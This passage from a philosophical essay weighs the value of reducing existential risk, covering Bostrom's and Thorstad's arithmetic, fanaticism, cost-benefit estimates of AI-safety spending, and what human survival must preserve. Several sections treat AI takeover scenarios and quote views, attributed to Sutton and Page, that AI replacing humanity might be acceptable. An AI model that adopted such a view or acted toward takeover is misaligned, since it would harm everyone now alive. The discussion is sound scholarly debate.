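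This reasoning assumes that the survivors would recover. If civilisation never came back, the 99% war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the gap between the two wars would be much smaller. The reasoning also counts the absence of people who would otherwise have been born as a loss, which many people reject. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, mentions several other reasons to agree with Parfit, including that extinction would leave human projects unfinished for ever and end every culture and family. These losses would be terrible, but they don't obviously grow with the number of people who might have lived, so they support giving much less weight to preventing extinction.

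### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom put numbers on the loss. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. Cutting existential risk by that much is therefore worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, because it leaves out settling space and running minds on computers. With space settlement, he puts the minimum at 10³⁴ years of biological human life. With minds on computers, it is 10⁵⁴ years, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if the last figure has only a 1% chance of being right, it gives an expected 10⁵⁰ lives.

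Bostrom had applied similar reasoning to delay in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though each year's delay in settling space means that an enormous number of possible people never live. The resources of space will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction wastes them all. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a twenty-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by two millionths of a percentage point. The answer can be very different if only people alive today count, as Bostrom assumed in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

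This arithmetic is the basis of maxipok. Bostrom admits that the rule is "not a principle of absolute validity", but recommends it for directing scarce altruism to where it does the most good. That is advice to donors and researchers with effort to spare. A government needs a further argument to justify taking away people's liberty with the rule. MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok even as a rule of thumb.

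### Thorstad's simple model

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count as much as present ones and that decision-makers should maximise expected value, but he objects to the arithmetic. Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by a cut in today's risk makes sense only if humanity lives out its billion years once it is past the present danger, and later centuries will have their own dangers.

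In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

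Suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of extinction this century falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, which is a cut of *fr*. If humanity survives the century, it gets this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

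The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. When *r* is higher, such a policy is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. No policy that affects only this century can be worth more than *v*.

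A cut in extinction risk of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. If *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century, a cut of *d* is worth *dv*/*r*, so the same cut is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%. In Bostrom's conservative case, a century contains a billion lives. At a risk of 20% per century, a cut of 10⁻⁸ is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million.

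This result is awkward for people who campaign against extinction by arguing that the risk is high. Thorstad shows that more generous assumptions help them only a little. In the simple model, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.1*v*. The figure rises to 0.5*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to time, to 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of time, and to about 60*v* if it grows with the cube, which might happen if humanity settled space in every direction at once. Without growth, a policy that somehow removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only about 0.56*v*.

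### The time of perils

Many longtermists reply that the risk of extinction will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it. If people get through this period, the risk could fall to almost nothing. Reducing the risk now would then protect a very long future.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

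*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*,

where *S* is the expected value of the safe future. The first part is always less than *v*. The second multiplies the cut in risk by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safety that follows. The table gives Thorstad's results, in multiples of *v*, for removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
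|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

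Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to pass and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by learning to act as a single community. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting humanity would give each of them at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction, which is far too small a change for the argument to work. The second is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas most of the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from new technology. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes,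 but Ord puts all such natural risks at one in ten thousand over the next century, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could presumably also reach Mars.

The fourth reason matters most for AI strategy, but Thorstad leaves it aside. Advanced AI might itself end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions this in a footnote and says a proper answer would need more space than one paper allows. If AI did this within this century and the later risk were 0.01%, his formula would value the same cut at about 200*v*. But the assumption that makes survival most valuable also makes permanent oppression more likely, because an entity able to suppress every danger could also suppress all opposition.

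### Three mistakes and the replies

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for errors in particular calculations, starting with Bostrom's. Cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is harder than it sounds, because for the cut to be worth 10⁸ lives, it has to apply to the total risk over a billion years (ten million centuries). For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century must be below two in a million, about a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% that many longtermists accept for this century. The present generation can't achieve this alone, because it has little control over what people do a thousand centuries from now.

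*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog reply, illustrates the problem using a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years, which leaves humanity about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. But humanity would still survive for a hundred million years on average, and a population of a billion would produce about 10¹⁵ lives in that time, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. His estimate is badly wrong only if the risk stays high.

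The next mistake is to ignore other dangers. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life through a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. With their highest estimates of the risk, the cost was between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. By the same reasoning, preventing extinction from AI is worth less if an engineered disease is likely to kill everyone a century later.

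The third mistake is to confuse the number of people a place could support with the number who will live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries, and many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 200 to 300 of them in expectation. Thorstad acknowledges that projections over many centuries are shaky, and that populations of digital minds might grow much faster if somebody programmed them to value expansion.

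The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that even a small chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true is enough reason to act on it. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to the 200*v* case above and 99% to the simple model. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 2.1*v*, twenty-one times its value under the simple model, and nearly all of that comes from the 200*v* case.

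In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025), a blog post responding to Chappell and others, Thorstad asks why the time of perils theory should get a probability as high as 1%. The theory needs the risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. People can invent any number of such stories. His own absurd example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which nobody gives a 1% chance. In an online discussion, he suggested that without a supporting argument the time of perils might deserve a probability of less than one in a million. At one in a million, the 200*v* case would contribute 0.0002*v*.

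Chappell could again increase the value at stake by imagining an even safer and far longer future. Thorstad could answer that we should assign that future an even lower probability. They disagree about whether the probability of a long future falls faster than its value rises, and current evidence is not enough to settle the question.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another response to Thorstad, has a better reply to the assumption of constant risk. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. At a constant 20% risk per century, that probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 969,000, and nobody knows enough about the distant future to be that sure. This is a good reason to reject the simple model as a forecast, but it doesn't show that any particular AI policy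 would make a very long future more likely. If a policy prevented extinction in 2040 but extinction happened in 2140 anyway, the policy would have added only a century of human life.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If the future might contain 10⁵² lives, even tiny changes in extinction risk become important. Suppose a government can either save a billion people for certain or cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰. The cut would save 10²² lives in expectation, so a government that maximises expected value must let the billion people die. Philosophers call this fanaticism. A fanatical theory prefers a gamble to any guaranteed good, however small the chance of winning, as long as the prize is big enough.

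Fanaticism is hard to avoid. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and can keep making similar swaps. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is about 2 in 10²², so the person will almost certainly die at once.

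Accepting every swap is reckless, but stopping at any point means turning down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to hold that every swap was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first, which makes the person's preferences inconsistent. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that accepting fanaticism is the least bad option, because theories that reject it have strange results of their own. Under such a theory, for example, the right choice today might depend on how well life went for people in ancient Egypt, even though the choice cannot affect them.

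Others would ignore very small probabilities. *Epistemics (Part 10)* cites proposed cut-offs ranging from about one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) to 5 in 10¹⁶ (the philosopher Bradley Monton). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the chance of preventing extinction may well be above the cut-off. They point out that people wear seat belts even though driving 500 miles carries only a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they think $1 billion of well-directed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

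Thorstad answers that the relevant probability is lower because several uncertain claims must all be true. The spending must prevent the catastrophe, later risk must fall and stay low, the population must grow enormously, and the moral theory that counts all these lives must be correct. If eight independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 10¹⁶, which is below even Monton's cut-off.

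This objection is much weaker against a policy that would greatly reduce the risk. If a halt to AI development lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone alive, which is worth taking seriously even without counting 10⁵² potential people. Very low estimates of risk also deserve some suspicion because, as Bostrom points out, the analysis behind them may contain a mistake. Suppose a safety report puts the risk from a launch at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

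### Prices that leave out the far future

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they regulate cars, medicines and pollution. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to disasters that kill at least five billion people, including extinction. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

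Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, including AI safety research, vaccine development and monitoring of waterways for new diseases. They assume it would reduce the risk of a disaster that kills at least five in nine Americans by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a US population of about 330 million, the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives or more. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

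The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible for the whole package, but we can infer little from it about AI safety research in particular, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost.

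Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis partly because the longtermist argument would justify policies that voters would not tolerate for long. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. The two methods also give very different values for small reductions in risk. If the government values an American life at $7 million, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth seven cents per person, or about $23 million for the whole country. Bostrom equates the same cut with saving a hundred million lives, which at $7 million each would be worth $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

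The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much to spend on the danger from AI alone. The US government values a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds this into a model where people give up some consumption now for a better chance of surviving. At the best level of spending,

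*s*/(1 − *s*) = *e* × *d* × *L*,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *d* is the remaining risk, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which means spending a little under 2% of income.

Jones's main calculation is more optimistic about what spending can achieve. It assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the optimal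 amount rises to 29.5% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, without counting future generations. But in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. A lexical rule would require spending even in these cases. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion* of the paper, praised its transparency but pointed to "huge uncertainty" about the inputs. The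 most important input is how much the spending would reduce the risk, and Jones has no data on that.

Prices like these also give a rough way to judge the worldwide halt. If the halt cut extinction risk by one percentage point over the next few years, it would be worth $70,000 to each American at the lowest official value of a life, or $3,500 a year if it lasted twenty years. A citizen who would need more than that to accept the monitoring and the loss of new medicines should oppose the halt. The figure is probably too high, because agencies usually derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid risks of about one in 10,000, and few people could afford to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk of one in a hundred. The method also works only for a temporary halt. Because it counts only people alive today, it would leave out most of the harm from permanent monitoring, as well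 as most of what extinction would destroy.

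## What must survive for survival to be worth having

Bostrom's arithmetic and the economists' prices are both based on the assumption that the lives saved would be worth living. But a policy that lowers the risk of extinction might also make people's lives much worse, or leave the future to beings that are not human. A government therefore has to decide what it wants to preserve before it decides how much to give up for survival.

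### Species, culture, good lives or intelligence

The simplest answer is that the species must survive. On this view, humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests this definition with three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. In the third, every person lives a wretched life, possibly under a repressive world government. The species survives in all three cases, but she suspects that most people would say humanity had not survived.

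If that is right, people care more about human abilities, achievements and flourishing than about the species itself. Finneron-Burns points out that, oddly, humanity could then continue without any humans if it consists of what humans can do.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, originally copied from human brains. Whether this counts as extinction depends on why extinction matters. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will want future people to resemble us in mind and body, while someone who wants good values to guide the future can accept descendants very unlike us, provided they changed for good reasons.

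Mogensen adds that, in the near future, an event is less likely to meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. That is true of an engineered pandemic, which would destroy the species, its culture and its intelligence together. Advanced AI is different because it could kill every human and leave intelligent life behind, or keep every human alive without any freedom. The table shows what would survive in five possible futures.

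| Future | Human species | Human abilities and culture | Lives worth living | Intelligent life from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus ends people's ability to reason | Survives | Lost | Unclear | Lost |
| A cruel world dictatorship lasts for ever | Survives | Mostly lost | Lost | Survives |
| Only computer copies of human minds remain | Lost | Survive | Survive if the copies are conscious and happy | Survives |
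| Conscious, flourishing AI replaces humans | Lost | Unclear | Survive | Survives |
| Unconscious AI replaces humans | Lost | Lost | Lost | Arguably survives |

No two columns match. A government that gave absolute priority to the first column would prefer the dictatorship to a flourishing civilisation of computer minds. If it gave absolute priority to the last column instead, it would accept either.

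### Jonas on existence and essence

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed protecting two of these things at once. He thought modern technology had made older moral rules inadequate, because they dealt with neighbours and contemporaries and assumed there would always be people. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that the presence of people in the world had itself become an obligation. Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle cannot establish this obligation, because the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, addressed more to public policy than to private conduct, that the effects of people's actions should be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

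Hans Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility* has a stricter version. As Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes it, nobody may ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole".

Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology*, explain that Jonas recognises a duty to ensure that future people exist and a duty concerning the condition they live in, and that the first takes priority. But by "condition" he means two things. One is wellbeing and happiness, which rank below existence. The other is the capacity to be "truly human", which includes the ability to take responsibility for one's actions. Jonas ties this capacity to existence itself, and emphasises "equally" that human beings exist and what they are.

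A rule that protects both existence and essence therefore can't rank existence alone first. Suppose a free society has a 4% chance of extinction. Its government could cut this to 1% by fitting everyone with a brain implant that prevents disobedience, and no later generation could remove the implants. If existence comes first, the government must fit them. The essence of humanity would matter only when two options carried the same risk of extinction, so the rule would hardly protect it. Jonas worried about this kind of policy. In the 1972 essay he discussed electrodes in the brain, and warned that relieving patients could easily lead to making people less troublesome for society.

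Jonas's principle has its own problem in this example, because it forbids both policies. The free society risks existence and the implants destroy the essence, and the principle rules out ever staking either one. Huemer found this difficulty in absolute prohibitions, and it is worse with two prohibitions than with one. To choose, the government needs a way to weigh a 3-point cut in extinction risk against the certain loss of human responsibility, and Jonas's principle doesn't provide one.

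He does sometimes seem to favour existence. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux quote, he calls for an emergency ethics "of preservation and prevention, not of progress and perfection". The first task, he writes, is to keep open the possibilities that come with the existence of the species. This is a good reason to put survival ahead of any particular ideal of human life, but not to preserve the species in a form that permanently closes those possibilities.

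To Jonas, the loss of human dignity would matter even if people were content without it. If our descendants never complained about losing it, he thought, their silence would be "the gravest accusation" against us. He also complained that representative government responds only to present interests, because "the unborn are powerless". According to the Claremont Review of Books, he considered whether Marxist autocracies might restrain technology better, and concluded that in practice they were just as devoted to it.

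The theory's foundation is its weakest part. Jonas argues that living things value their own continued existence, so there is value in nature itself, and that a parent's care for a child is the model for all responsibility. Paul Ricœur objected that biology shows at most that life tends to continue, which is not enough to support a duty to preserve what is authentically human. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux reply that, for Jonas, even simple organisms do more than maintain themselves, because they constantly change and reach beyond their present state. In *Responsibility* (2017), Chernilo is sympathetic to Jonas but finds something naive and troubling in his direct appeal to nature. Someone who rejects the biology can keep the principle but needs another reason to think extinction is bad.

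### Why extinction would be bad

Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad, and why. Some think it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing would be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children. Others think the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss, perhaps a much greater one. A third group thinks a world without people would be better than one with them, although most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. All three groups can agree that a superintelligence should not kill eight billion people, but they disagree about what a government may do to prevent it.

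Suppose the only way to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development is a permanent world dictatorship. It might be mild, with people healthy and fairly content but forbidden to read history, choose their work or question their rulers. Or it might be so cruel that most lives are not worth living. On the view that only suffering and early deaths matter, either dictatorship could be justified for a time, because it might save everyone now alive. After that, it could be justified only by how it treated the people living under it, since continuing the species has no value of its own on this view.

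If the further loss consists of future wellbeing, whether survival is better than extinction depends on how good the future lives would be. The cruel dictatorship is worse than extinction, but the mild one may be far better, because it could contain an enormous number of fairly good lives. On this view, liberty counts only to the extent that it makes people's lives go better.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares this view with the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Someone can want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible, just as someone who values a great work of art can want to preserve it without wanting more copies. If we simply add up happy lives, trillions of people living all at once, followed by extinction, would be no worse than the same number spread over a very long history. Valuing humanity for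 its own sake avoids this awkward result.

Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than a monument. A monument can last with no additions, but a forest disappears unless new trees grow, so preserving humanity requires creating new people. This seems to clarify Frick's view more than refute it, since Frick can want enough new people for humanity to continue without wanting as many as possible.

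Frick finds humanity special for qualities that include rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. The mild dictatorship would suppress several of these. Frick writes that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". His view therefore gives much less support to the mild dictatorship than simply adding up wellbeing does, and probably none to the cruel one.

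In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. Neither case would shorten readers' own lives, yet Scheffler expects that they would lose heart and stop seeing the point of much that they do. By contrast, people are quite calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

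He also thinks people would be justified in losing heart. A drug that made them falsely believe that humanity had a future might cheer them up, but they would be mistaken to go on valuing their activities as before.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, doubts that a necessary condition for valuing things must matter more than the things themselves. Oxygen is also necessary for everything people care about, but they don't care about it more than their children. He also notes that if people need a future only to give meaning to their own lives, a few more generations might be enough. Scheffler's argument would then support preventing extinction this century, but would give little reason to care about the billion years Bostrom counts.

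Johnston's most important point for AI policy is that human survival alone isn't enough to make present projects worthwhile. If people's descendants were all passive food for aliens, or members of crime families fighting across the galaxy, those projects would lose their point, as they would if humanity went extinct. He isn't sure Scheffler would accept this, but finds it hard to see how anyone could hold the original claim without it. If Johnston is right, knowing that a permanent dictatorship was coming might demoralise people almost as much as knowing that extinction was.

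Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong earlier people who made great sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Many who made such sacrifices died fighting tyranny. A government that preserved the species by setting up a permanent dictatorship would betray them, even if it kept faith with others who sacrificed for later generations.

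### Does humanity have value beyond its members' wellbeing?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that the wellbeing of future people is enough to explain why extinction is bad. He admits that views like Frick's are more attractive at first, but objects that they can't explain how much the value beyond wellbeing is worth.

He imagines a future in which every life is barely worth living, then makes the lives slightly bad, one at a time, until they all fall just short of being worth living. Defenders of additional value would presumably say that the first future is better than extinction and the last one is worse, so their answer has to change at some point in the sequence.

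Suppose there are a million lives, each worth either 1 or −1. If only wellbeing counts, the future becomes worse than extinction as soon as more than half of the lives are bad. If humanity's existence adds a value of 100,000, the future becomes worse than extinction only once more than 550,000 lives are bad, because their total is then below −100,000. But nothing explains why the added value should be 100,000 instead of 90,000. A defender could make it so small that a single additional bad life outweighs it, but then it would hardly ever affect whether the future is better than extinction.

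Defenders could also say that the two kinds of value can't be compared precisely. For example, neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have settled it. Fanciullo replies that defenders would still have to say where the imprecise comparison ends and the future becomes definitely worse than extinction, and that any such point would be arbitrary.

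Fanciullo's argument proves less than he suggests, because the same difficulty arises whenever two different goods conflict. Nobody can derive the exact number of lives that would justify banning public gatherings during an epidemic, yet lives and freedom of assembly both matter. He gives good reason to doubt that anyone knows how large humanity's additional value is, but much weaker reason to think that there is none. His argument does create a problem for anyone who uses humanity's final value to defend a harsh AI policy, because a government can't tell how much misery or lost liberty that value would outweigh without at least a rough estimate of its size.

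### If AI replaces humanity

Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone and builds a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. This is the worst possible outcome, or close to it, if the rule is to protect human beings, but it doesn't count as extinction if the rule is to protect intelligent life that originated on Earth.

Some influential people in AI have suggested that it might be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked an audience to consider whether it would be "so bad" if AI took over and killed everyone, since humans had succeeded earlier forms of life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

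A more moderate argument is that replacement by AI would be a terrible tragedy but not an astronomical one. Eight billion people would die, but a valuable civilisation could continue without them. Someone who believes this has less reason to accept huge sacrifices to slow AI down, especially if faster progress would save lives through better medicine.

The argument depends on how good the successors' future would be. On Bostrom's conservative figures, the human future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. If the AI civilisation were exactly as valuable, the loss from its takeover would be only the eight billion people it killed, about a millionth of the loss from an extinction that left nothing behind. But if it were even 1% less valuable, the further loss would equal 10¹⁴ lives, or 12,500 times the number of people killed. So someone who accepts Bostrom's figures can't dismiss the astronomical loss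 just by thinking that AI successors would probably have some value. And if the AI civilisation were 1% more valuable, the same reasoning would imply that killing all of humanity was good, which many people will see as a reason to reject the reasoning.

The two rules also rank dangers differently. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no intelligent successor, but a hostile superintelligence that did the same would itself be a successor. A government that cared only about intelligent life might therefore launch a dangerous AI as insurance against a pandemic.

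Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote both Sutton and Page in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on their book's website, agree that minds matter whatever they are made of, and they want people to build superintelligence one day. But they think that if companies rush to build it, it may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares also call killing everyone a grotesque tragedy, whatever comes afterwards.

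Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans and caring about other minds both support backing off from building superintelligence for now. This holds only if a rushed superintelligence would leave a nearly worthless future. Someone who expected it to be conscious and kind to other minds could still object to the human deaths, but not on the grounds that the long-term future would be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject permanent human control on any terms. They describe a future fixed forever to the values of 21st-century humans as dystopian.

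Other views of humanity's value are less definite. If humanity is valuable because of the special capacities Frick lists, an AI that reasoned, responded to moral reasons and appreciated art might have the same kind of value. But anyone who wants to conserve what already exists would still see replacing humanity with such an AI as a loss, just as a splendid new cathedral doesn't make up for demolishing an old one. Jonas wanted the world to contain beings who can take responsibility, and some future AI might be able to, but he also wrote of a duty to human beings in particular.

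The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial. They come from people's own attachments and projects, much as parents have special reasons to care for their own children. People can resist being replaced without thinking that humans are the best possible form of life. But partial reasons have limits. Few parents would think that caring for their children justifies treating others in any way necessary. There may also be limits on what the present generation can impose on later ones to keep the species going.

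### Futures worse than extinction

Fanciullo compares two outcomes. In one, people go on being born for ever, but every life is miserable and there is no chance of improvement. In the other, people stop being born and the last generation lives out its natural lifespan. He thinks the second is clearly better. Jonas might disagree, because he wrote that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness. But few of the other views described here would support choosing the first outcome, and even Jonas's own principle would not if the misery destroyed people's capacity for responsibility.

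Maximising the chance of survival can be the wrong choice if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and permanent misery −100. A free society has a 95% chance of a good future and a 5% chance of extinction, so its expected value is 95. A dictatorship lowers the chance of extinction to 4%, but leaves a 90% chance of a good future and a 6% chance of permanent misery. Its expected value is 90 − 6 = 84, so it is the worse choice even though humanity is more likely to survive under it.

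Maxipok avoids this mistake because it counts permanent misery as an existential catastrophe too, but it doesn't account for how bad each catastrophe would be. Suppose two policies each have a 90% chance of a good future. If the first fails, everyone dies, and if the second fails, everyone suffers forever. Maxipok wrongly ranks the two policies equally.

People with a suffering-focused view think preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. In the most extreme version, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. A painless end to all life would then be better than a future containing a single headache, which most people find absurd. A milder version gives suffering extra weight. Suppose a future contains 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the total is 95 − 50 = 45, and survival is still worthwhile. If it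 counts twenty times as much, the total is 95 − 100 = −5, and extinction would be better.

There is also a factual dispute about how much suffering the future would contain. Mogensen describes several reasons for pessimism. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Todd May takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of how people treat animals, and people might treat artificial minds the same way if they saw them only as tools. Parfit was more hopeful and wrote near the end of his life that our descendants "might" make the future very good, though as Mogensen says, this is far from a prediction that they will.

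### The option to improve things

The usual reply to such pessimism is that survivors keep their options open. If the future turns out badly, people can reform it, and if life proves not worth living, they can stop having children, but nobody can reverse extinction. The present generation should therefore secure survival and leave the larger question to people who know more.

This can be a strong argument. Suppose the future has an equal chance of being worth 100 or −150. Its expected value is −25, so extinction looks better. But if people living in the bad future would notice the problem and end it after a loss of only 10, the expected value becomes 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. If the chance that they would do so is *c*, the expected value is

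−25 + 70*c*,

which is positive when *c* is above about 36%. Pessimism about the future is therefore not enough to make extinction preferable. A pessimist also has to think that people would probably fail to correct their mistakes.

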